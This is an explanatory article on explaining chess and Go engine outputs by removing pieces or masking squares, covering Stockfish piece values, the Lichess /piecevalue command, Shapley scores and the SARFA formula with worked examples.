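# Explaining chess and Go engine moves by removing pieces and masking squares

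## The idea and its background

Piece removal is a way of explaining what a chess or Go engine does. An engine is a program that plays the game and evaluates positions, and the best engines have long been much stronger than human players. An engine outputs a move and a score without giving a reason for either. To find the reason, researchers remove a piece from the board, run the engine again, and see how the output changes. A large change counts as evidence that the piece mattered, and a small change counts as evidence that it did not.

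### The basic loop

The analyst runs the engine on an ordinary position, deletes one piece, runs the engine again and records the difference in output as that piece's score. The analyst then puts the piece back and repeats the process for each of the other pieces. Colouring each square in proportion to its score gives a saliency map, which highlights the most important squares. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) sets out this procedure for board games, treating the 64 squares of the chessboard as the features to score.

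The simplest score is a subtraction, which Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, write as

v(x) = E(P) − E(P without x)

where P is the position, x is the piece, and E is the engine's evaluation, its single number for how good a position is. Suppose the evaluation is +1.2 pawns in White's favour, and −2.1 once a white knight has gone. The knight's score is then 3.3 pawns. Beginners learn a fixed price list (pawn 1, knight 3, bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9) that goes back to the eighteenth century, so this knight is doing slightly better than the average knight. Removing a black piece usually raises the evaluation, and its score comes out negative.

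The kings stay on the board, because a chess position without a king is illegal. A full board of 32 pieces therefore takes 31 runs of the engine, one for the original position and one with each of the other 30 pieces removed.

### Terms from the two games

A chess king is in *check* when an enemy piece attacks it, and the player must respond to the attack immediately. *Mate* is a check that no legal move can answer, and it ends the game. A piece *guards* a square when it could capture an enemy piece that landed there. A *pin* restricts a piece because it stands between an enemy queen, rook or bishop and its own king or another valuable piece. A *discovered check* occurs when a piece moves and opens a line for a piece behind it to attack the enemy king. Removing a single piece can create or undo any of these. For example, removing a pawn that shields a king from a rook leaves that king in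 check at the start of the altered position.

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the stones don't move after they are placed. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a *chain*. An empty point directly next to a chain is one of its *liberties*. Filling an enemy chain's last liberty *captures* the whole chain, which is removed from the board. The *ko* rule forbids a player to retake a single stone immediately if that would restore the previous position. Deleting a stone by hand leaves an empty point, which adds a liberty to every chain next to it.

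### What an engine returns

Engines have traditionally expressed evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +200 means White has an advantage worth roughly two extra pawns. The scale is now less closely tied to material, and the developers of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, set it so that an evaluation of 1.0 pawn means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

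Many researchers convert centipawns to a percentage first. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use the formula of the chess site Lichess:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

This conversion gives 50% for a level position, although Stockfish's documentation puts the chance of a draw there at nearly 100%. The figure is easier to read as an expected score, with a draw counting half, than as a chance of winning. The conversion also changes how much removing a piece appears to matter. A loss of 300 centipawns takes a level position from 50% to about 25%. The same loss takes a position at +1300 from about 99% to about 98%, so a piece that looks important in centipawns can look negligible as a percentage.

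The *Q-value* is the engine's estimate of the result if a given move is played, so a position with thirty legal moves has thirty Q-values. If an engine only evaluates positions, a user can still get a move's Q-value by playing the move, evaluating the new position, and converting that evaluation to the mover's point of view. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to compute 15 billion Q-values, at 50 milliseconds each. In principle, a position's evaluation equals the Q-value of its best move.

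A *policy* is a neural network's probability for each legal move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program whose network learns its policy by imitating how the program's own search is divided among the moves. These probabilities are not Q-values, which estimate the expected result of each move. A move with a probability of 2% may be sound if most of the search went to a slightly better one. The network also returns an expected result for the position, between −1 (loss) and +1 (win).

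### A single pass and a search

A network can produce these outputs in one pass, without trying any moves. A search does try moves. In minimax, the textbook version, the program plays out its own moves and the opponent's replies to some depth, evaluates the final positions, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the best defence. Stockfish works this way but discards most branches early. At depth 50, version 15.1 followed only about 1.5 moves at each turn, so it can miss a short mate that a plain search would find sooner. It compensates by searching many positions, over 500 million a second for Stockfish 18 on the fastest hardware. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs simulated continuations, steers them toward moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried, and averages the results.

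Search makes an engine much stronger. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. The network reached a rating of 2292 Elo when it played directly from its policy, and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations. By the usual Elo formula, the version with search should score about 96% against the version without it.

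Newer networks do well without search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took the strongest network the Leela project has released, which solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles in a single pass. They raised this to 94.9% with further training. They describe such play as master strength and avoid the word "grandmaster" because the ratings behind that label come from online blitz and pools of engines. They also found that in 71% of the original network's failures, the right move was its second choice. Such near-ties matter for piece removal because a slight shift in the probabilities can reverse the order of the top two moves.

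When the network is run without a search, a saliency map shows how removing a piece changes the network's first estimate. With a search, the map also reflects how the removal affects the evaluation of thousands or millions of further positions, nearly all of which lack the piece too, and which branches the search keeps.

### How a board enters a network

An AlphaZero-style network receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, or *planes*. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the layout. The first twelve planes use ones and zeros to mark where each type of piece stands, with six planes for the side to move and six for the opponent. A knight on f3 is a one at f3 in its side's knight plane and a zero at f3 in the other eleven. Further planes record repetitions of the position, the side to move, whether each player may still castle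 (move king and rook together) on either side, and two counters. The board always appears from the point of view of the side to move.

The network also receives the seven positions before the current one. Each position takes 14 planes (twelve for pieces, two for repetitions), so the eight positions take 112. Seven more planes for colour, castling and counters bring the total to 119. The Go input has only 17 planes, two for the stones in each of eight positions and one for the colour to play.

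The newest Leela networks arrange the same information by square. In the design described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), each of the 64 squares is a separate token, a unit of input with its own list of numbers. The list has twelve yes-or-no entries for the current position and twelve for each of the seven positions before it.

This encoding complicates deleting pieces. It represents an empty square as twelve zeros and has no entry for "contents unknown", so blanking a square in the piece planes marks it as empty rather than hiding what is there. The castling planes are separate, so deleting the rook on h1 leaves a one in the plane for kingside castling unless the analyst clears that too.

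The history is a larger problem. If the analyst removes a piece only from the current board, it still stands on the seven earlier boards and then vanishes without a capture, which never happens in a real game. McGrath and colleagues found that the history improves performance only marginally, but Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) point out in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* that it allows a network to give different outputs for the same position depending on how the game got there. Entering the altered position with no history avoids the vanishing piece, but the designs then differ in how they fill in the missing boards. AlphaZero uses zeros, and Chessformer repeats the earliest position it has.

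### Why this evaluation, and why this move

Removing a piece can help explain why the engine gives a position its evaluation or why it ranks one move above the others. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, explicitly distinguishes the two. To see why the distinction matters, suppose a position has three legal moves with Q-values, as expected scores, of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55. The engine plays the first move, and the evaluation is 0.80. If removing a piece lowers the values to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25, the evaluation drops by 0.30, but the order of the moves and the gaps between them stay the same. That piece strongly affects the evaluation but has almost no effect on the choice of move. If removing a different piece instead changes the values to 0.58, 0.60 and 0.55, the evaluation drops by only 0.20, but the engine now plays the second move.

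In a real example from Puri and colleagues, White plays a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight on a4 guards that square. White's queen, on d1, plays no part. Removing the queen still lowers the evaluation heavily, as it would in almost any position, so a map drawn from evaluations marks it as important. Removing the knight, by contrast, weakens the bishop move in particular.

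Puri and colleagues designed their score, SARFA, to explain moves, whereas Spinnato explains evaluations with Shapley values, which average a piece's contribution over many combinations of the other pieces. Two such maps of the same position can disagree without either being wrong, because they explain different things. For example, the queen may help hold White's position together even if it has no bearing on why the engine chose a bishop move.

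### Where the method comes from

The technique comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made that probability drop sharply, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball".

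Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, applied the idea to programs that play video games. They objected to the grey square because it adds new edges and a new colour, which might even push a classifier toward "elephant". They blurred a small patch of the screen instead, and drew one map for the policy and another for the estimated value, an early form of the distinction between explaining a move and explaining an evaluation. In Pong, their maps showed that just before the program's winning shot, its output depended almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly on the ball. They concluded that the program had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent, which watching it play had not revealed.

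Chess players came to the same habit in a different way. Spinnato credits José Raúl Capablanca, world champion in the 1920s, with the advice to simplify a position to see its structure, and the writers Mark Dvoretsky and Jesús de la Villa with encouraging students to remove pieces in their heads and ask whether the position would improve. A strong player knows that the imagined position is only an aid to thought and can ignore any absurdities the missing piece creates, whereas an engine evaluates the altered position as it stands.

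Hammersborg and Strümke argue that the contribution of a single chess piece is hard to isolate, because adding or removing one is likely to change the whole nature of a position. Blurring one patch of a photograph, by contrast, leaves it much the same. They still consider it useful to ask which pieces an engine needs to see in order to find the best move.

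## What changes when one piece is removed

The simplest score for a piece is the engine's evaluation before the piece is removed minus its evaluation afterward. Chess players can get this score from built-in commands in two programs. The results can differ sharply because one command evaluates positions with a network alone, while the other runs a search for every piece.

### Stockfish's piece values

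Stockfish's `eval` command prints a breakdown of the current position's evaluation. In June 2021, the developer Tomasz Sobczyk added a value for each piece to this printout. According to his note on the change, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), the method is to remove a piece, evaluate the position, and put the piece back.

Stockfish's source code shows that the program runs its network on each altered position with the same side to move. It does no search and does not check whether the position is legal.

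Sobczyk's sample position has 25 pieces and Black to move. White is a pawn down, but the network puts White ahead by 1.54 pawns. These are some of the scores:

| Piece | Score |
|---|---|
| White queen, d8 | +12.4 |
| White rook, g2 | +6.03 |
| White rook, b1 | +4.81 |
| White pawn, g5 | +0.50 |
| Black queen, g6 | −5.04 |
| Black bishop, g7 | −3.32 |
| Black bishop, e8 | −1.62 |
| Black pawn, e5 | +0.12 |
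| Black pawn, h4 | +1.17 |

All scores are from White's point of view, so a minus sign is normal for a black piece. The plus signs on the two black pawns mean that the network rates Black's position higher without them. The e5 pawn blocks the long diagonal of Black's bishop on g7, and the h4 pawn blocks Black's rook on h5. Without the h4 pawn, that rook attacks the white king on h1 while it is Black's turn to move. No legal game can reach such a position, but the network still returns an ordinary-looking number for it.

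Each score measures the effect of removing one piece while all the others stay on the board, so the scores need not add up to the evaluation. The 23 scores here total about +16.2, whereas the evaluation is +1.54.

The sign convention has confused users. PrettyHardy posted some of these boards in a chess forum thread, *piece values NNUE of Stockfish 15.1* (NNUE is Stockfish's type of network). Another user asked why Black's pieces scored below zero when the pawns of both colours scored above zero. The thread also gives White's h2 pawn a score of −0.17 in the starting position, which would mean that White is better off starting without it. One explanation in the thread is that losing the pawn opens the h-file for an attack.

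Stockfish never used these values to choose a move. Its developers removed them from the command in April 2026, a change listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026).

### A search for every piece

The `/piecevalue` command in LiChess Tools, a browser extension for Lichess, does the same subtraction with evaluations from a search. It runs Stockfish on the user's computer, by default to depth 20, or ten moves by each side. The extension's developer, who posts on Lichess as TotalNoob69, introduced the command in *The REAL value of chess pieces* and used Stockfish 16.1 for the examples there. The command rounds each value to a tenth of a pawn and draws a piece larger or smaller when its value is far from the usual one. One user reported waiting about two minutes for a board.

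`/piecevalue` gives each value from the perspective of the piece's owner, so a useful black piece has a positive value there and a negative one in Stockfish's own table.

The two tools disagree mainly because of tactics. A network run alone gives a static evaluation, a judgment of the board as it stands, which the encyclopedia entry *Evaluation function* describes as inaccurate when there are tactical threats. Readers of the developer's post supplied an example. After 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6 3.Qh5, White's queen threatens mate on f7, a beginner's trap called scholar's mate. `/piecevalue` gives Black's h7 pawn a value of −7.1. As a reader of *The REAL value of chess pieces* explained, the pawn stands between Black's rook on h8 and White's queen on h5, so without it Black takes the queen. A search finds that capture on the first move it tries, while a network without a search has to recognise from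 the pattern of pieces that the queen can be taken.

A search also lets both sides change their plans after the removal, so a piece's score reflects only what the other pieces on its side cannot replace. In the same position, one reader expected Black's g7 pawn to score highly because it can stop the mate by advancing to g6. Its value is modest because Black can also defend with the queen, on f6 or e7.

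In actual play, Stockfish adjusts the network's output before using it. In Sobczyk's sample, these adjustments change the raw +1.54 to +2.38. The search also adds noise, because two searches to depth 20 discard different branches, so a difference of a tenth of a pawn between them means very little.

The tools can give very different values for the same piece, such as the h2 pawn. According to the developer's post, White's lowest-valued pawn in the starting position is the e-pawn, which a reader puts at 0.4. The h2 pawn must therefore be worth at least 0.4 with a search, whereas the network alone gives it −0.17. The Stockfish versions differ (15.1 and 16.1), but that is unlikely to explain the change of sign. Most chess players would also expect the searched value.

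### Reading the numbers

A value near zero can mean several things. In the Najdorf variation of the Sicilian Defence, a common opening, the developer found an h-pawn whose presence made no difference. In a puzzle position from the same post, a black rook on f8 has no value because Black will lose it in every sensible continuation, so deleting it only brings the loss forward. In scholar's mate, other pieces can also do the g7 pawn's job. A piece may also help in one way and harm in another, and the two effects may cancel. The value is near zero in all of these cases, so a user has to look at the board to tell which one applies.

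Values near 100 appear when the owner would be mated without the piece. They represent a lost position on a scale of pawns, so a piece valued at 90 is not worth ten times as much as one valued at 9. One reader reported a white c-pawn worth 91.6. In the comments on *The REAL value of chess pieces*, the developer guessed that without this pawn Black would have a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) and would then promote either that pawn or one of two others to a queen.

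On the Lichess percentage scale, a drop of 7.1 pawns in the engine's evaluation from a level position lowers the expected score to about 7%, and a drop of 91.6 pawns lowers it to nearly zero, so the two differ by only about 7 percentage points.

A side's pieces can have high values even when it is doing badly. In the developer's puzzle, nearly every black piece has a very high value because Black's position is collapsing and removing any one of them would be disastrous. A comfortable position with pieces to spare would produce much lower values.

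### What one removal mixes together

Deleting a piece does at least six things to a chess position at once, and the subtraction returns their combined effect.

- **Material.** The owner has one piece fewer for the rest of the game. This part is present in nearly every score, and it is why queens tend to stand out on a map whatever they are doing.
- **The piece's own moves.** Every move the piece could have made disappears, including the chosen move if this was the piece that made it.
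- **Blocked lines.** Queens, rooks and bishops of either colour can now pass through the square. The −7.1 of the h7 pawn comes from this effect.
- **Guarded squares.** Enemy pieces can land safely on squares that the piece protected, and friendly pieces that relied on it become easier to capture.
- **Its role as a target.** An opponent who was about to win the piece no longer has anything to win, and an opponent who had tied up two pieces attacking it has them free again.
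- **Escape squares.** A piece standing next to its own king occupies a square the king might need. An enemy piece may be guarding such a square. In both cases the removal gives the king somewhere to go.

A piece's material value is usually a reason to keep it, but its other effects can help or hurt its side. A pawn in front of a castled king shields the king from attack but also blocks its escape. If these two effects are each worth two pawns, they cancel out, so the pawn's score shows only its material value and a reader of the map would think the pawn has no other effect on the position.

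### A worked example: mate on the back rank

In this position it is White's turn to move. Capital letters are White's pieces, and *n* is Black's knight.

```
8  . . . . . . k .
7  . . n . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

White wants to play the rook to e8, where it would check Black's king along the eighth rank. The king could not step forward because its own pawns occupy f7, g7 and h7. Only Black's knight on c7 prevents this, because it guards e8 and would capture the rook. The table shows what happens after Re8 with different pieces missing.

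| Missing | Result of Re8 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The knight captures the rook |
| Knight | Mate |
| f7, g7 or h7 pawn | The knight captures the rook |
| Knight and f7 pawn | The king escapes to f7 |
| Knight and g7 pawn | The king escapes to g7 |
| Knight and h7 pawn | The king escapes to h7 |

A map made by removing one piece at a time gives the knight an enormous score. Beginners are taught that a knight is worth three pawns, so nearly all of the score comes from guarding one square. A network run without a search might miss this, because it would have to recognise the mate without playing out the moves. If it relied mostly on material, it would score the knight at about three pawns.

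Both tools give the three pawns small scores. While the knight stands on c7, removing one pawn has no effect on whether Re8 is mate. Yet the mate depends on all three pawns. Once the knight is gone, removing any one of them saves Black from immediate mate, so each pawn goes from being mildly useful to Black to having a large negative score. The map of single removals correctly shows that Black's position depends on the knight, but it doesn't show why. To find the reason, an analyst has to remove pieces in combination, which raises the question of how to divide the credit among them.

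Even with the knight in place, the pawns matter a little to a search that looks further ahead. Suppose White plays the rook to e7 instead, attacking the knight. The knight has to move, and e6 is the only square that saves it without allowing mate, because Black can then answer Re8 by moving the knight back to f8. If one of the pawns were missing, the king would have an exit and the knight could go to several other squares. Removing a pawn therefore leaves Black with less material but more freedom, and the score shows only the net effect.

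### A pawn that harms its own side

Spinnato describes a position in which a white pawn helps Black. White has a king on c4, a queen on a8, a rook on f3 and a pawn on f4. Black has a king on f7, a queen on g1, a rook on d7 and pawns on e6, e7, g6 and g7. Black is winning easily, and Stockfish gives White an expected score of 3%.

The f4 pawn stands between White's rook and Black's king. Without it, the rook gives check along the f-file. The king cannot move because White's queen covers e8, f8 and g8, the rook covers f6, and Black's own pawns occupy the other adjacent squares. No black piece can capture the rook or block the check. The altered position is therefore checkmate if it is Black's turn, but illegal if it is White's turn, because Black's king is already under attack.

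Spinnato's score for the pawn is −0.16, on a scale where 1 is a certain win for White. This score is a Shapley value, so it also reflects many altered positions where other pieces are missing and the mate does not work. Removing only the pawn, with Black to move, would raise White's expected score from 0.03 to 1, so the pawn's presence changes the score by −0.97. Both numbers are negative, meaning that the pawn harms White, but they differ by a factor of six. Spinnato explicitly warns that a piece's averaged score does not show how much the evaluation would change if that piece were removed.

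White cannot act on either number, because a player cannot take a pawn off the board and this one can leave the f-file only by capturing. Spinnato recommends such scores as teaching aids, and they are useful here because seeing that the pawn is in the way teaches a student where the mating pattern lies. But the student would be wrong to conclude that the pawn was a mistake or that White should try to give it up.

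### Is the altered position close to the original?

Methods that explain a model by changing its input usually look at inputs similar to the original one. If small changes have small effects, a simple sum of the effects describes the model well in that neighbourhood. Hammersborg and Strümke argue that chess positions have no such neighbourhood. They show two positions that differ only in where one black pawn stands. The same group of pieces is mostly inert in the first position but threatens mate in one move in the second, so a player would treat them as different problems.

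Removing a piece barely changes the input to the network. The twelve piece planes of an AlphaZero-style network hold 768 numbers for the current position, and deleting a piece changes one of them, whereas an ordinary move without a capture changes two. But the smallest possible change to a board is still one whole piece on one square, so we can't remove part of a piece to see which way the evaluation is heading.

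In their 2023 preprint, Hammersborg and Strümke called such methods "not viable" for chess. They softened this in the 2024 journal version, where they called the lack of close positions a problem.

The disagreement between Spinnato and Hammersborg and Strümke is smaller than it looks, because they are asking different questions. Hammersborg and Strümke want to know which information on the board the network uses to make its prediction. Spinnato starts from the chess teacher's question of whether the position would improve without the piece, which makes sense however much removing the piece changes the position. If deleting a knight allows mate in one, that large change answers the teacher's question, and a method that allowed only small changes would miss it.

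A masking method can give low importance to a piece that is essential to the position. Hammersborg and Strümke trained a network together with a second one that learned to hide information the first didn't need. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the pair gave low importance to the king that was about to be mated. They attribute this to the king standing beside a rook in a common arrangement, which let the network infer where the king was without seeing it. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its importance rose.

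The h7 pawn in scholar's mate may well be a similar case. Black's h-pawn is nearly always still on h7 after three moves, so a network could probably evaluate the position without using its input from that square. Deleting the pawn still changes the evaluation by seven pawns. The closeness objection is a good reason not to read the −7.1 as a measure of how much the network uses h7, but not a reason to doubt that Black would win a queen if the pawn were gone.

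### Two ways for a score to mislead

A score can mislead even when the engine evaluates the altered position perfectly, because that position is a different game. It can also mislead because the network evaluates the altered position badly. The two problems look the same on a saliency map but need different remedies.

The h7 pawn is an example of the first. With the pawn removed, Black really would win the queen, and a stronger engine or a longer search would confirm it. The value is misleading only if the reader takes it as a measure of the pawn's role in the actual game, where the rook on h8 cannot reach the queen and Black has to deal with a threat of mate. To avoid this mistake, the reader has to check whether the moves the engine would play in the altered position are relevant to the original one.

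The second failure is that removing a piece can produce an off-distribution position, one unlike any in the network's training, where its output may be unreliable. Not every removal does this. A middlegame with a knight missing looks much like a game in which a player has blundered a knight, and a search constantly reaches such positions. The starting position without the h2 pawn is more unusual. A legal game could reach it if a black knight captured the pawn and went home while White's pieces moved out and back, but hardly any real game would. That may be why the network's evaluation of the h2 pawn differs so much from the one found by search, although a static evaluation can also be wrong in normal positions.

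Piece values can also be unreliable when removing a piece leaves a king in check. The `eval` command gives no final evaluation when the side to move is in check, but the part that computes piece values doesn't test the altered positions for this. In Sobczyk's sample, deleting the black bishop on e8 opens the line from White's queen on d8 to Black's king on g8. The bishop's surprisingly low score of 1.62 therefore comes from a static evaluation of a position in which Black is in check.

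Stockfish's network has eight alternative sets of final layers. Each set is used for a different range of four piece counts and has learned only from positions in that range. Sobczyk's position has 25 pieces, so the engine uses the set for 25 to 28, but the same printout on Next Chess Move also lists the outputs of the other seven sets. Six of these put White ahead, by between 0.43 and 1.60 pawns. The set for 29 to 32 pieces puts Black ahead by 1.37, almost three pawns away from the output the engine uses. So part of a network can be roughly right or badly wrong outside the range it learned from, and its output looks equally confident in both cases.

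This also affects the piece values directly. Taking any piece off that board leaves 24, so every altered position uses a different set of layers from the original. The two sets' scores for the unaltered board differ by 0.06 pawns, which is trivial compared with a rook's value but half the score of the black pawn on e5.

None of this shows how often removing a piece makes a network misjudge the position. Spinnato mentions that many altered positions could not arise from the original game, but does not measure how well the engine evaluates them. Hammersborg and Strümke's network could guess the king, but this is only indirect evidence because that network had trained with hidden squares.

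An analyst can check individual scores by searching the altered position for longer. There are many altered positions, so it is tempting to rush each search. Spinnato allowed Stockfish five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one. If a score changes a great deal with more time, the first evaluation was unreliable. If it barely changes and still seems strange, as the −7.1 would, the engine is probably right about the altered position, and the score seems strange because the analyst is comparing two different games.

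## Separating the chosen move from the other moves: the SARFA score

SARFA compares the chosen move with the alternatives, before and after a piece is removed. Puri and colleagues designed it in response to two earlier methods from work on Atari video games.

### The earlier scores

Greydanus and colleagues measured changes in value and changes in policy separately:

value score = ½ (V − V′)²

policy score = ½ Σ (π(a) − π′(a))²

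V is the network's estimate of the expected result, and π(a) is its output for action a. The sum runs over all actions, and the prime marks the altered input. Squaring discards the sign, so a helpful piece and a harmful one look the same. It also exaggerates large changes, so a drop of 9 pawns scores 40.5, nine times as much as a drop of 3 pawns, which scores 4.5.

For π they used logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities in its last step, because logits gave sharper maps than probabilities did. But logits can change without changing the policy. For example, adding 2 to each of thirty logits leaves every probability unchanged but gives a policy score of 60.

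Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, looked only at the action the program took. They painted over one object at a time, such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, with the background colour and computed

w = Q(chosen) − Q′(chosen)

The value w keeps its sign, so it is positive for a "good" object and negative for a "bad" one. In chess, w is almost the same as an ordinary piece value. If the chosen move is still the best one after the piece is removed, its Q-value equals the evaluation in both positions, so subtracting the Q-values gives the same result as subtracting the evaluations.

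The value score and the drop in Q both mark White's uninvolved queen in the Bb6 position, because removing it lowers the evaluation and the Q-value of Bb6 by about nine pawns each. The Q-values of the other moves also fall by about nine pawns, but neither method takes this into account.

The black pawn on c6 causes a different problem. Puri and colleagues report that removing it improves another bishop move, Bb4, and leaves the value of Bb6 unchanged. The drop in Q correctly gives the pawn no importance, but the policy score marks it as important because the policy shifts toward Bb4.

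Later work on Atari programs supports the complaint about counting every action. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) replaced the learned numbers in a network's output layer with random ones. The maps based on the policy score changed relatively little, even though this layer has the most direct influence on which action the program takes. Maps based on a score that uses only the chosen action depended much more on what the layer had learned.

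### Building SARFA step by step

SARFA stands for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. *Specificity* means that a removal should count if it lowers the chosen move's value relative to the other moves. *Relevance* means that a removal should count for less if it mainly changes the other moves' values relative to one another.

The calculation starts with the moves that are legal both before and after the removal. A softmax then turns their Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

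P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

where the sum runs over all the moves b on the list, including a. Only the differences between Q-values affect the result. If every move loses nine pawns, each exponential shrinks by the same factor, the factor cancels, and the shares stay the same. This is how SARFA gets rid of White's queen.

Specificity is the fall in the chosen move's share:

Δp = P(chosen) − P′(chosen)

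This number alone cannot separate the knight on a4 from the pawn on c6. The share of Bb6 falls if Bb6 gets worse, and it also falls if Bb4 gets better. So the next step leaves out the chosen move and takes a second softmax over the remaining moves, which gives a distribution R before the removal and R′ after it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, compares the two:

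KL = Σ R′(a) × ln(R′(a) / R(a))

It is zero if the other moves keep their relative standing, and it has no upper limit. Puri and colleagues convert it to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that nothing has changed among the other moves:

K = 1 / (1 + KL)

The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp:

SARFA = 2 × K × Δp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. For White's queen, K is 1 and Δp is 0, so an ordinary average would give 0.5 and the harmonic mean gives 0. In the SARFA paper's comparison with pieces marked by experts, the harmonic mean also did better than the other ways of combining the two numbers.

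SARFA takes much more computation than piece values do. In a position with thirty removable pieces and thirty legal moves, piece values require one evaluation per removal, whereas SARFA requires a Q-value for each move after each removal, or about 900 Q-values.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves with Q-values of 3, 1 and 0.5 pawns, and the engine plays the first. The exponentials of these values are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.65, so the chosen move's share is 20.09 / 24.45, or 0.821. These numbers and those in the examples below are hypothetical and do not come from Puri and colleagues. We now compare three different removals.

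(a) All three moves fall by 9, as they would without White's queen.

(b) Only the chosen move falls, from 3 to 0, roughly as it would without the knight on a4.

(c) Only the second move rises, from 1 to 4, roughly as Bb4 does without the pawn on c6.

In case (b) the chosen move's share drops to 0.186, so Δp is 0.635. The other two moves have not changed, so K is 1 and the score is 2 × 0.635 / 1.635, or 0.777.

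In case (c) the share drops to 0.263, so Δp is 0.558. Among the other moves, the second move's portion rises from 0.622 to 0.971 and the third's falls from 0.378 to 0.029. The KL divergence is 0.356, so K is 0.737 and the score is 0.635.

| Removal | Value score | Policy score | Drop in Q | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All moves fall | 40.5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (b) Chosen move falls | 2 | 0.309 | 3 | 0.635 | 1 | 0.777 |
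| (c) Another move rises | 0.5 | 0.339 | 0 | 0.558 | 0.737 | 0.635 |

The value score here uses the best Q-value as the evaluation, and the policy score uses the softmax shares as probabilities. The policy score for case (a) would be 121.5 if it used the Q-values as logits instead.

SARFA is the only one of the four that scores the queen at zero and also ranks the knight above the pawn. The relevance term is meant to suppress cases like (c), but the pawn still gets about four-fifths of the knight's score. With K fixed at 1, the pawn would score 0.717, so the relevance term lowers its score by only about a ninth. A piece that supported the chosen move less strongly, so that removing it lowered the move's value from 3 to 2, would score only 0.323, and the irrelevant pawn would appear twice as bright on a map.

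SARFA also handles the targets of a move better than the drop in Q does. *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes the black rook and queen as important to Bb6 because the move exploits where they stand. Removing Black's queen makes every White move better, but Bb6 improves less than the others because it has lost one of its targets. If the chosen move gains 7 pawns and the others gain 9, Δp is 0.438 and the score is 0.609. The drop in Q is −7, so by that measure the queen counts as a "bad" object, and a reader could not tell that Bb6 targets it.

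### How much the relevance term does

The relevance term has so little effect in case (c) because the second move was already the main alternative. It held 62% of the second distribution before the removal, so even a huge improvement could only raise its share to 100%. As the share of one of the other moves approaches 100%, the KL divergence approaches ln(1/r), where r is that move's original share. For r = 0.622 the limit is 0.474, so K can't fall below 0.678.

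Δp, meanwhile, keeps growing as the second move improves. If the removal raises that move to 6 rather than 4, SARFA rises from 0.635 to 0.730, and it approaches 0.743 as the move improves further. So an irrelevant pawn looks more important the more its removal helps the main alternative.

Damping is stronger when the improved move was one of many. Suppose the chosen move is at 3 and twenty others are at −1.5, so the chosen move's share is 0.818. If one of the twenty rises to 4, Δp is 0.564. Both figures are close to those in the previous example, but the improved move started with only a twentieth of the second distribution. The KL divergence is therefore 2.52 and the relevance term K is 0.284, which gives a score of 0.377, about half what it would be if K were 1.

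According to Puri and colleagues, SARFA removes the c6 pawn from the saliency map. The formula could do that if Bb4 had been an unremarkable move before the pawn was taken off the board, but if Bb4 had been White's second choice, the pawn would probably still appear on the map.

Relevance can also lower the score of a piece that is a good reason for the move. In scholar's mate, White's bishop on c4 is essential to the threat that Black has to meet, and removing it makes most of Black's other moves playable again. Black has several defences, and the ones it did not choose dominate the distribution over the other moves before the removal but not after it. This makes the KL divergence large, which lowers the bishop's score. If Black had only one defence, all the alternatives would rise together, their relative standing would hardly change, and the bishop would score highly.

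For example, if a defence is worth 0, twenty other moves are worth −5, and removing the attacker makes all 21 moves equal, the attacker scores 0.909. If one of the twenty is instead a second defence worth −0.2, the attacker's score falls to 0.412, though the threat is the same. One could argue that the lower score is right, because the threat explains why Black defends but not why Black picked this defence over the other. But a student looking at the map would probably still want to see the attacker.

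*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) deals with the same difficulty by choosing its altered positions more carefully. Its experiments required changes that would spoil the best move of Leela's chess network, but many candidates did so only by making another move extremely good, for example by putting the opponent's queen where it could be captured. The procedure kept changes that brought the best move's probability below 10%, discarded those that also made the move clearly worse according to a weaker model, and picked the one that least changed the weaker model's probabilities overall. A saliency map can't discard changes this way because it needs a score for every piece.

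### The units of Q

Puri and colleagues do not specify the units of the Q-values in the softmax, and the choice of units changes the map because exponentials are very sensitive to scale. In centipawns, the Q-values of the worked example are 300, 100 and 50, and the chosen move's share equals 1 to more than eighty decimal places.

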